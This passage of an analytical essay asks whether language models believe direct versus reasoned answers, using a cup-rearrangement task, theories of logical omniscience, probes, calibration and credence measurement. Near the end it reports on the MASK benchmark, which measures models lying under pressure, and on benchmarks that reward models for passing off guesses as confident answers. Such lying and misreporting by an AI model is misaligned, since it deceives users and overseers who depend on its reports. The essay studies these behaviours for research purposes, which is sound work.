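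The algorithm must be part of the agent's state because otherwise the definition would be too easy to meet. For any yes-or-no question, either a program that always returns "Yes" or one that always returns "No" gives the right answer. Any agent could run both, but it has the answer only if it knows which one to use. Similarly, a network that always prints "yellow, green, blue, red, white" is right about some lists only because its fixed output happens to match the answer.

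Suppose a forward pass can count the odd rearrangements in a long list but can't find the final order. For each of the 120 possible orders, we ask whether the agent knows that it is the final one. A sound algorithm can return "No" for the 60 orders that the count rules out. The correct answer is "Yes" for one of the other 60 and "No" for the rest, but the pass can't determine which one, so the algorithm must return "?" for all 60. An instruction to name a single order doesn't allow that output.

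The definition also assumes that the algorithm finishes within one "round", a unit of time that the person building the formal model chooses. Longer calculations have to be spread over several successive states. If a round is one forward pass, the language model doesn't believe the final order when it answers directly, but comes to believe it once it has written the chain. If a round is long enough for the whole chain, the language model believes the order before writing a word. Halpern and colleagues allow whatever length is convenient. One pass seems the right choice for comparing direct answers with reasoned ones, because a longer round would hide the difference between them.

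The formalism alone gives no reason to prefer one verdict about the language model over another, because it can describe them all. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare algorithmic knowledge with three other approaches, one of which simply lists what the agent knows. In the most permissive setting, all four can represent any state of knowledge. They differ in what they can represent when the agent has to consider at least some worlds possible, which matters once probabilities are involved.

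### Belief after n steps

Bjerring and Skipper's solution adds reasoning steps to the model of belief. They write Bp for "the agent believes p" and ⟨n⟩Bp for "the agent believes p after some n steps of reasoning", where each step applies one rule of inference. If an agent believes p after one step and "if p then q" after two, it can combine them with one more step, so it believes q after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.

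They allow impossible worlds, an idea from Hintikka, to account for conclusions the agent has not yet reached. In one such world, the list and the starting order are as given, but the red cup ends up in the wrong place. Someone who hasn't worked through the list can't rule this world out, and so can believe the premises without believing the conclusion. Reasoning adds conclusions to what is true in each of these worlds, one step at a time.

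The number n also measures how much an agent can do without effort. A competent agent need not already believe the easy consequences of its beliefs, but it can reach any of them within n steps when someone asks. This does not make the agent omniscient, because being able to take each step does not mean that it has taken them all.

If a language model applies one entry of a thousand-entry list to the current order at each step, it can believe the final order after a thousand steps but does not believe it before then. The chain of reasoning produces the belief that the model's reasoned answer expresses. A direct answer can't misreport that belief, because the model gives it before the belief exists.

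Two changes would make the account fit transformers better. It counts every application of a rule, but a forward pass can apply many rules at once, as in the pairwise method. So n should count rounds instead. Each agent's n should also vary by task, since a model can take more steps in one pass on some tasks than on others.

### Information that is available for some purposes

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man, Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we deny that he believes this, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither.

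Elga and Rayo's solution is an access table, which lists the information a person can immediately use under each condition. They apply it to the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people who fail to find one know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. They can use this information to write the word, but not to search for it by its ending.

An access table for the language model might look like this.

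| Condition | What the model can use about the final order |
|---|---|
| Asked for the third entry in the list | Nothing |
| Asked directly whether the final order is odd or even | Which 60 orders are possible |
| Asked directly for the final order | At most, which 60 orders are possible |
| Asked for the final order after writing out all the earlier ones | The final order |

Elga and Rayo suggest ascribing a belief only when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with that belief. Someone who believed that the cups were in a certain order could say so when asked and could go straight to the red cup. The model can do neither until it has written the chain. Elga and Rayo reject the rule that an agent believes something if the information is available under at least one condition. Under that rule, the last row would mean that the model believes the answer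 even when it answers directly.

They do allow for information that an agent produces on demand. Following Rohit Parikh, they compare it to a bookseller who prints each book when a customer orders it. The customer doesn't care whether the book was in stock, as long as it arrives quickly. An answer that one forward pass can compute might therefore count as available in advance, while an answer that takes thousands of tokens would not.

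This account works best for failures of recall. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answer about the state flower of Texas may be a case like Jack's, if the model has stored the fact but can't retrieve it halfway through a chain of lookups. The cups are harder to explain this way. In the version that Elga and Rayo prefer, each row of the table contains coherent probabilities over possible worlds, so a row that includes the starting order and the whole list must also include the final order. They could reply that a direct answer never has the whole list available together, even though the model can report any single entry. But the model is missing the result of combining the entries, whereas a puzzle solver who can't think of "dreamt" is missing a single item.

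Other philosophers make belief relative to a question. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* that this approach avoids some forms of the omniscience problem but runs into closely related ones. It also has trouble with the language model, because the question is the same whether or not the model writes a chain of thought, and only the circumstances in which it answers differ.

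### Should the cost of computing decide what counts as knowing?

Aaronson argues that the amount of computation required is already part of what people mean by "know". In 2011, the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The description "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" also picks out exactly one number, and a program could eventually find it, but nobody would have called it a known prime. Aaronson's explanation is that there is a fast method for computing the digits of 2^43,112,609 − 1 from that expression, but no known fast method for computing the digits of the next prime from its description. "Fast" here means in time polynomial in the number of digits.

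An example from Stalnaker shows why this matters for belief. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but can't quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, although the same fact answers both questions. Aaronson suggests that knowing an answer usually means knowing how to answer a family of similar questions in a reasonable time. Here the two families are multiplication, which is easy, and factoring, for which nobody knew a fast method on ordinary computers when Aaronson wrote.

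An agent that knows how to do two things presumably knows how to do one after the other, but an old result of Alan Cobham's shows that combining abilities in this way need not lead to omniscience. Cobham started from simple functions such as addition and multiplication and added rules for combining them. One rule is that if f(x) and g(x) are efficiently computable, so is f(g(x)). The smallest collection that contains the starting functions and obeys all the rules consists of exactly the functions computable in polynomial time. An agent could therefore know how to do everything these rules let it build from its abilities and still not know how to play perfect chess on boards of every size, which provably takes more than polynomial time.

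Polynomial time is too loose a standard for comparing direct and reasoned answers. Following a list of cup rearrangements takes time proportional to the list's length, so the task counts as easy by that standard. A standard that separates the two kinds of answer has to limit serial depth, for example by replacing polynomial time with TC0. An agent can also combine abilities of this kind without becoming omniscient. Connecting two fixed-depth circuits gives another fixed-depth circuit, but following a list requires one such connection for every entry. If TC0 and NC1 differ, an agent can know how to apply any single rearrangement in one pass without knowing how to follow lists of every length.

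Aaronson raises several objections to the proposal. An agent that already knew how to compute every polynomial-time function could never learn a new algorithm for one. The proposal also leaves unclear which family a question belongs to. Deciding whether 432,150 is composite counts as hard for people if the family is large numbers in general, but as trivial if the family is numbers that end in 0. Aaronson suggests that what matters is whether the person has a fast method for some family and recognises that the question belongs to it. The same goes for a model given the thousand-entry list with only two real moves.

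The last objection is that the theory describes questions of unlimited size. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take around 10⁶⁰ steps. Because that number is fixed, the theory alone cannot explain why nobody who knows the rules can play perfectly. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the omniscience problem, except in the limiting case where questions grow without end. The proposal also does not settle the case of short lists of cups, where a model's failure may have nothing to do with depth.

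### Credences about settled facts

An agent that doesn't yet believe any particular answer can still have a credence in each possible answer. But the standard theory of probability has its own version of the omniscience problem, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated this with a bet on a remote digit of π. The digit is settled, so the theory requires the bettor to be certain of it, even if computing it would cost more than the prize. A credence of 1/10 in each possible digit seems much more reasonable.

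Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give another example. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem in the next few seconds. Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Watson should obviously look at it, but under the standard theory he is already certain of the answer, so even the slight effort of looking would be wasted.

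Dropping all the rules of probability would allow too much. It would be irrational, for instance, to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Yet Elga and Rayo show that no credence function can respect every obvious implication while ignoring all the others. Let A₀ state the starting order and the list, and let Aₖ add to A₀ the correct order after k entries. Each of these statements obviously implies the next, and a statement can't be more probable than something it implies. With q for the agent's credence and n for the number of entries, this means that

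q(A₀) ≤ q(A₁) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

If the agent is certain of the list, it must be certain of the final order. Elga and Rayo avoid this result by giving the agent a separate credence function for each condition in its access table.

In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a simpler requirement, that people's credences respect a logical fact only once they know it. Someone who has just received the list of cups can treat all 120 orders as equally likely. They don't have to rule out half of the orders until they have counted the odd entries, or be certain of the right order until they have worked through the list. This describes the person with the cups well, but it places no demands on someone who never thinks anything through.

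The statistician I. J. Good called a probability "dynamic" if it can change through thinking, without new evidence. His main example was chess. The rules settle the result of perfect play from any position, but the probability a player assigns to winning can reasonably shift a little with every line of play they examine. With the cups, someone who has counted the odd entries and then follows the list one entry at a time should assign 1/60 to each remaining order until the last entry, when the probability of the correct order should jump to 1. Qwen3-32B's answers to parity questions showed a similar jump after the last digit.

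### Prices that no trader can exploit

Hacking and Good left open which credence is rational before the computation is done. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, answer this question with a market. Each statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's credence in φ on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow, reliable process keeps proving more statements.

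A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Its possible gains and losses on day n are found by valuing its cash and shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with what has been proved by then. The logical induction criterion is that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can exploit the market. A reasoner that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor, and *Logical Induction* (2016), a longer paper, gives an algorithm that meets it.

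The digits of π show how the criterion leads to sensible credences. Suppose the market keeps offering shares in claims that some very remote digit is a 7, always at 20 cents. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, a trader who sells the shares makes an average of 10 cents on each, with no limit on the total profit. At 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying. If nobody can predict the digits quickly, only a price that settles at 10 cents leaves no such opportunity. *Logical Induction* proves more generally that a logical inductor learns to use suitable statistical averages for statements whose truth looks random.

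Polynomial-time traders are too powerful for the cups problem because they can follow the list entry by entry and buy the right order. We can adapt the criterion to a single forward pass by allowing only fixed-depth traders. Suppose a share in each order costs 1/120 of a dollar and pays $1 if that order is right. A trader can count the odd entries in the list and buy one share in each of the 60 orders that remain possible, spending 50 cents for a certain $1. This profit disappears if those 60 orders cost 1/60 of a dollar each and the others cost nothing. Under the assumption behind the 1 in 60 ceiling, no other fixed-depth method has a noticeable advantage on long random lists.

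So the rational credence depends on how much the agent can compute before it has to answer. An agent limited to one pass over a long random list should assign 1/60 to each of the 60 orders that parity allows, while an agent that has written out the chain without mistakes should assign 1 to the right order.

However, the criterion rules out only unlimited profits over an unlimited time, so a logical inductor can set bad prices for any finite period before it improves. The criterion therefore cannot be used to show that a particular credence about a particular list is irrational. The argument for 1/60 is about what to do with many such lists.

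Such credences also explain why it makes sense to reason before answering. Suppose naming the right order wins $60. A direct answer is worth $1 on average, and a reasoned answer that is right 95 percent of the time is worth $57, so writing the chain is worthwhile if it costs less than $56. An agent already certain of the right order would have no reason to pay for the chain, just as Watson would have no reason to look at the note.

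Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors come to trust their own reasoning. In the cup task, an agent could be 95 percent confident that it will name the right order after a chain of thought, while giving no particular order a credence above 1/60.

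## Do the tests proposed for belief in language models admit such answers?

An answer that a model picks from many equally likely ones would fail most of the tests researchers have proposed for belief in language models. But under several of these tests, the model could still have a credence in that answer, and an outright belief about whatever it did work out.

Suppose a model answers directly after a long random list of cup rearrangements. The forward pass has correctly counted the odd rearrangements, which leaves 60 possible orders, and it gives each a probability of 1/60. Each order has a single-token label, and sampling selects the label for "blue, green, yellow, red, white".

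### A mark for truth inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that the usual ways to find out what people believe don't work on language models. One can offer a person a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, by which the model marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and then uses that mark to work out what to write. They set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser extent.

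Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly starts with simple questions, such as whether there are chairs in the room, before moving on to topics like monetary policy. The test set would exclude long lists of cups, since nobody expects a direct answer to them to be right. A model can therefore meet this condition however badly it does on those lists.

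In a footnote, they suggest also testing calibration on claims that the model could not know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. The cups suit this test. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counting the correct order as 1 and the others as 0, so lower is better. Ignorance, with credences of 1/120 in all 120 orders, scores 0.992. An informed guess that reflects credences of 1/60 in the 60 remaining orders scores slightly better, at 0.983. If the guess is instead an outright belief, with full confidence in the named order, it scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong. That averages 1.97, about twice as bad as ignorance.

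Coherence requires beliefs to be consistent and credences to obey the rules of probability, and neither should change with the wording. The representation must also cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The credences in the cup example can pass many such checks. For example, they add up to 1, and the credence that the red cup is fourth should be 1/5. The named order does much worse, because asking again will almost certainly produce a different sampled order.

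Even the credences are not perfectly coherent, because the list logically determines the final order. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence, which people lack too. Models may also fail easier checks. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Freedman and Toni found in 2025 that models could not report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability.

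Uniformity requires a model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about the cups. If the model represented the named order as true in the same way as "Paris is in France", that would be a reason to count it as a belief. There is some evidence against uniformity in general, since Marks and Tegmark found that the representation of truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

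They also found that probes work better at later layers when sentences combine more claims. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a model may have to evaluate "A" and "B" separately before it can evaluate "A and B". If so, marking a sentence as true takes several layers in sequence, and a single pass could have too few layers to mark a claim about a long list.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by changing the representation. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it switch from the umbrella to the newspaper, the model was probably using that representation.

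The model's count of odd entries could meet this condition. If researchers changed the internal result from even to odd, the probability should move to the other 60 orders. But the named order can't meet it, because sampling picks the order after the pass has finished, so nothing in the pass could have relied on it. If the model writes the order colour by colour, later passes do rely on the earlier colours. After "blue, green, yellow", a model that has worked out that the order is even can only finish with "red, white". However, it would rely on the earlier colours in much the same way if it had been told to make up an order.

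### What a probe can mistake for a belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already tested probes that other researchers had proposed as belief detectors. They trained the probes on LLaMA 30B's activations, using true and false statements on several subjects. The probes were right 81 to 83 percent of the time on scientific facts that were not in the training data, but only 37 to 41 percent of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated scientific facts to between 53 and 60 percent. The probes had probably learned some feature that merely coincided with truth in their training data.

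Even an accurate probe may not reveal the model's credences, because the probe is trained to be right, regardless of how the model uses the information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting stock prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good, but they are not what he believes. In the cup example, a probe might find the count of odd entries in the activations and assign 1/60 to each of the right 60 orders. That would not be the model's credence if the model ignores the count and spreads its answers over all 120 orders.

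A method called contrast-consistent search trains a probe without being told which statements are true. The probe gives one value to a statement, p⁺, and another to its negation, p⁻. Training minimises

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two values add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty, however unsure the model is. Such a probe can't be used to distinguish a guess from a belief, because it could give a value near 1 for a slight preference. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests it also did little better than chance, usually because it had only learned which sentences contained a negation.

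They add that coherence can't distinguish truth from other properties that obey the same rules, such as being true and commonly believed. Another such property is being the order that the model is about to name. Exactly one of the 120 orders has this property, so the probabilities across them add up to 1. A perfectly coherent probe might therefore be detecting only the next word, the possibility that Han and colleagues tested for in chains of thought.

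Levinstein and Herrmann propose training probes on chances as well as on facts. If an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, the right value for "the ball drawn is purple" is 0.4. A sufficiently precise probe of this kind could be tried on the cups. If it gave about 1/60 to each of the 60 orders, that would be evidence that the model was no more confident in the order it named than in the others.

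### When do the rules of coherence apply?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that the rules of rationality apply to some language models but not to others. A person with contradictory beliefs can be irrational, but a toaster can't be, because the rules don't apply to it.

Their argument starts from the premise that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states function correctly whenever they help with prediction, whether or not they are true. So none of them are beliefs, and because the text is full of contradictions, there is no reason to require the model to be consistent. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for those states. They can then be beliefs, and the rules of coherence apply to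 them.

To apply these rules to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence by the probabilities of its possible replies to "Is it the case that p?":

credence in p = A / (A + D)

Here A is the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" or "sure", and D is the total for replies that dissent. The formula leaves out replies that do neither.

The formula uses the probabilities immediately after the question, so it measures the credence behind a direct answer. If the model's replies reflect what it has computed about the cups in that pass, its credence in the correct order is about 1/60, even if it would give that order 95 percent of the time after a chain of thought. The formula is also sensitive to output biases. It would assign the small Qwen3 model that answered "yes" to every question about logical conclusions a credence above 1/2 in every conclusion,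 including the invalid ones.

The philosopher James Joyce argues that credences should obey the rules of probability because, for any credences that break the rules, there are others that obey them and have a better Brier score whatever the truth is. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.3 in each of the 60 remaining orders, which adds up to 18 instead of 1. Lowering each credence to 1/60 improves the score whichever order is correct. A model that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to avoid credences that break the rules.

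A forced guess is harder to classify. It also aims at the truth, in the sense that it is wrong if it is false. But someone who has to guess the order twice can reasonably name a different one each time, whereas someone who finds that they hold two contradictory beliefs should give up at least one. The rules of coherence therefore seem to apply to the model's credences and to its belief that the order is one of the 60, but not to its forced guess. The formula supports this reading, because a credence of 1/60 in the named order makes the model far more likely to answer "no" than "yes" when asked whether that order is correct.

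Hofweber and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell why a model is incoherent. It may be failing to follow the rules, or it may have correctly learned from contradictory text. Limited depth is another possible reason, since one pass may not be enough to work out everything that follows from what the model believes.

### Do these methods measure credences at all?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible but unproven that models have credences. Researchers usually try to measure credences by asking the model how confident it is, by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, or by reading off the probability of a word such as "Yes". Keeling and Street argue that these methods might fail even if models do have credences.

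When a model states its confidence, the sampling procedure draws that statement from several it could have produced. Counting many answers reduces this problem, but the counts depend on settings that the user chooses. One is the temperature, T, which divides the model's score xₖ for each token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

Suppose that at T = 1 one order of the cups has a probability of 2 percent and the other 59 are equally likely. At T = 0.1, that order's probability rises to about 10 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as T approaches zero. A low temperature can therefore make a model repeat an order that is only slightly more probable than the others at T = 1. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from the full distribution. Even then, they argue, nobody has given a positive reason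 to think that the frequencies of the answers reflect the model's credences.

Output probabilities raise a different problem, because they apply to tokens, while credences apply to propositions. Keeling and Street reject a formula almost identical to the one with A and D. If "yes" and "no" count because they express attitudes to the proposition, then "probably" and "unsure" should count too, but there is no obvious way to combine their probabilities into one number. The probabilities also change when the question is reworded.

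Hofweber and colleagues leave out some of these replies because they treat "I am quite sure that p" as the assertion of p plus a comment on the speaker's state of mind, and whether that comment matches the credence is a separate question. This reason applies less well to "unsure", which neither asserts nor denies anything. When a model cannot work out an answer in a single pass, "unsure" may be its most accurate reply, but the formula leaves it out.

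A better reply to Keeling and Street is that no single measurement has to equal the credence. One thermometer may be unreliable, but if different instruments agree and predict the readings of other instruments, there is probably a temperature they all measure.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) used this approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* to test whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's answers to many different questions. They tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gives a higher average result. For each case, the model answered 16 separate prompts.

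| Type of prompt | Number | Example from the kidney disease cases |
|---|---|---|
| Report of likelihood | 3 | Give the probability of disease as a number from 0 to 1 |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20 percent |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

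Someone who maximises the expected result would treat the last three examples alike, saying yes in each when the probability is above 20 percent.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision j, they modelled the probability of a yes as

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). The constants αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case, and βⱼ is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. A reported probability varies randomly around z.

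After fitting the constants on some of the cases, they took new cases, estimated z from the likelihood reports alone and predicted the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood reports. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance, and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

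Predictions for the strongest models were also accurate for types of decision and subject areas not used in the fitting. This is some of the evidence that Keeling and Street found missing, since it connects what models report to what they choose. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave more than 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. But Keeling and Street understand a credence as a mental state that helps cause behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

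To examine how the degree of belief changes during reasoning, they also had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases in each area, and drew five probability reports after each piece. About half of the variation in the reports for the same case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Reports also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case.

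The prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so these results are about reasoned answers. The method could be adapted to direct answers about the cups by having a model name an order and then offering it a bet on that order. A credence of 1/60 would justify accepting only if the prize were more than 59 times the possible loss. The best bet in the study paid 19 to 1, so accepting it at that credence would lose two thirds of a point on average. A model that had only guessed should therefore refuse the bet, while one that believed its answer would be expected to accept. The guessing model should also bet about the same on each of the 60 remaining orders, including the one it named.

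### How MASK treats unstable answers

A test for lying has to establish what a model believes, because a lie contradicts the speaker's belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a model says under pressure to mislead with what it says when asked neutrally. They define its belief as the answer it gives without pressure, provided its answers to related questions agree.

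To find this belief, the benchmark puts the neutral question to the model three times. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, the benchmark adds two indirect questions about related details. Another language model then extracts each reply's position. If the replies disagree or show that the model doesn't know, the benchmark records "no belief" and doesn't count the case as a lie.

This procedure would exclude most answers about the cups. Three independent draws from 60 equally likely orders agree 1 time in 3,600. Three guesses about the red cup's place would agree 1 time in 25. If a model guessed at random on a yes-or-no question, all five replies would be consistent 1 time in 16, so the procedure is weaker when there are few possible answers.

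It is weaker still when the guesses are stable. If the software always chooses the most likely token, a model that barely favours one order will give it all three times. Indirect questions might reveal that this is only a guess, but the benchmark adds them only for yes-or-no questions. It also doesn't check belief for the group of prompts that state the relevant facts directly. Skipping the check is reasonable for a stated fact, but not for everything that follows from it, such as the final order of the cups.

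The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model does not lie, so cases of "no belief" raise it. Smaller models have more such cases, so they may seem more honest than they are. When Ren and colleagues left these cases out, models trained with more computation still tended to lie more often, but the correlation was weaker.

### A dispute about belief, or about language models?

None of these accounts treats a single printed answer as enough to show belief, and none gives a good reason to count the named order as a belief. They disagree about what else belief requires. Suppose a model's bets and reports about the cups all fit a credence of 1/60, but the model uses a different internal mechanism for each type of question. On Smolin and Wilder's approach, it is useful to describe this model as having that credence. Herrmann and Levinstein would say it has beliefs in some sense but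 no single belief-like representation. If the model had been trained only to predict text, Hofweber and colleagues would deny that it had any beliefs.

Philosophers disagree about whether belief in general requires internal representations. Some hold that having a belief just means behaving in ways that the belief would predict, while others require the right kind of internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't need internal representations, but they require them for language models because the models' behaviour offers little evidence and their internals can be inspected. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken the first reason, at least for the strongest models.

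People can be inconsistent too. In a blog dialogue by Jessica (2026), *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, an audience member objects when a speaker attributes beliefs to models. The speaker replies that it is also unclear what people's beliefs are, or whether those beliefs are consistent.

Other disagreements are specific to language models, such as which temperature to use and how to get from tokens to propositions. It is also unclear what has the belief. Researchers can restart a model from the same question many times and let it reason differently each time, which they can't do with a person. Smolin and Wilder therefore distinguish the model, meaning its trained weights, from an instance, meaning the model together with a particular text. An instance that has worked through the list of cups in writing may believe the cups are in a certain order, while an instance of the same model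 that has only read the list does not.

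## How can an experimenter tell a guess from a belief, and what does this do to measured consistency?

Several imperfect signs together can show which questions a model is guessing on, but no single sign separates a guess from a belief. An experimenter who doesn't check for guesses can badly overestimate how inconsistent a model is. In the example below, direct and reasoned answers disagree on 26 percent of questions, and guesses account for about 87 percent of those disagreements.

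### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model should be less confident in a guess than in an answer it has worked out. This difference is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that base models, which have only been trained to predict text, are well calibrated when they answer directly. For each question they drew 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such experiments, and the result held for both maths problems and trivia, and for both small and large models. So when a base model's direct answers are spread over many possibilities, the most common one will usually be right only about as often as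 it appears in the sample.

In their explanation, a model that is right only 60 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident could predict text better by lowering the probability of its top answer in those cases, and training tends to find such simple improvements. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is usually easy for a direct answer, but for a maths problem with a chain of thought, the model would have to predict the result of reasoning it has not yet done.

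As this explanation predicts, base models lost their calibration when they reasoned about maths. On school problems they became underconfident, because the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but made up well under 100 percent of them. Further training can also break calibration, usually by making models overconfident, so a chat model's answer may be a guess even when the model gives it a high probability.

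Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared direct and reasoned confidence in seven chat models on MMLU, taking the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Every model was more confident after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. In five of the seven models, reasoning widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, the gap widened for all seven, so a change of answer cannot explain the effect. A likely reason is that after reasoning, the model's context already contains an argument for one option, so the probability of that option partly reflects how clearly the text supports it.

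Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning improves the calibration of the confidence that models state in words. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models are consistently better calibrated than similar models that do not reason. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that letting reasoning models reason for longer made them more overconfident. Both findings can be true, since the first compares different kinds of model and the second varies the length of the reasoning.

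It also matters which confidence the experimenter asks for. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's chance of solving a problem, judged from the question alone, from the chance that the answer it has just reached is correct. They trained models to report both, but neither is a credence in the direct answer. On tests outside the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by about five points on average during reasoning that led to a right answer, and lowered it by about four when the answer was wrong.

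Good calibration can also be uninformative. A model that is right on 74 percent of a test and reports 74 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but an experimenter cannot tell from its reports which answers it guessed. One of the training methods that Finlay and colleagues compared had a similar result. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.023, but the model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one in just 51 percent of pairs. An experimenter should check both calibration and how often right answers get more confidence than wrong ones.

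### Why models guess instead of saying "I don't know"

Most tests give a model a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that guessing is then always the best policy, however unlikely the guess is to be right. For example, naming one of 60 equally likely orders of the cups still earns 1/60 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests may therefore be training them to present guesses as answers.

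Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has probability c of being right, the expected score is

score = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if c is greater than t. With a threshold of 50 percent, a wrong answer loses one point, so a random guess among four options loses half a point on average, and a guess among 60 orders loses almost a whole point.

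The same rule can help an experimenter identify which direct answers are guesses. If a model answers when wrong answers carry no penalty but says "I don't know" at a confidence threshold of 50 percent, it probably did not take its answer to be true. If it still answers at that threshold, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the rule or misjudged its own confidence. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

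### Predicting mistakes from the question alone

A model's activations can show that it is likely to answer wrongly even when its words do not. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of six open models at the last token of each question, before the model answered. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on trivia questions it went on to answer correctly and on those it got wrong. Their probe scores a new question by how far its activations lie along the direction of this difference.

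They then tried the probe on other kinds of question. The table shows how often the probe gave a higher score to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong, where 50 percent is chance.

| Type of question | Pairs ranked correctly, across six models |
|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 73–88% |
| Simple sums | 78–86% |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 59–77% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 50–60% |

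The signal therefore carried over from trivia to other facts and to simple sums, but hardly at all to maths problems with several steps. The maths result is a failure of transfer, because probes trained and tested on the same type of question did reasonably well on every type. An experimenter who wants to detect guesses on maths problems should train the probe on those problems.

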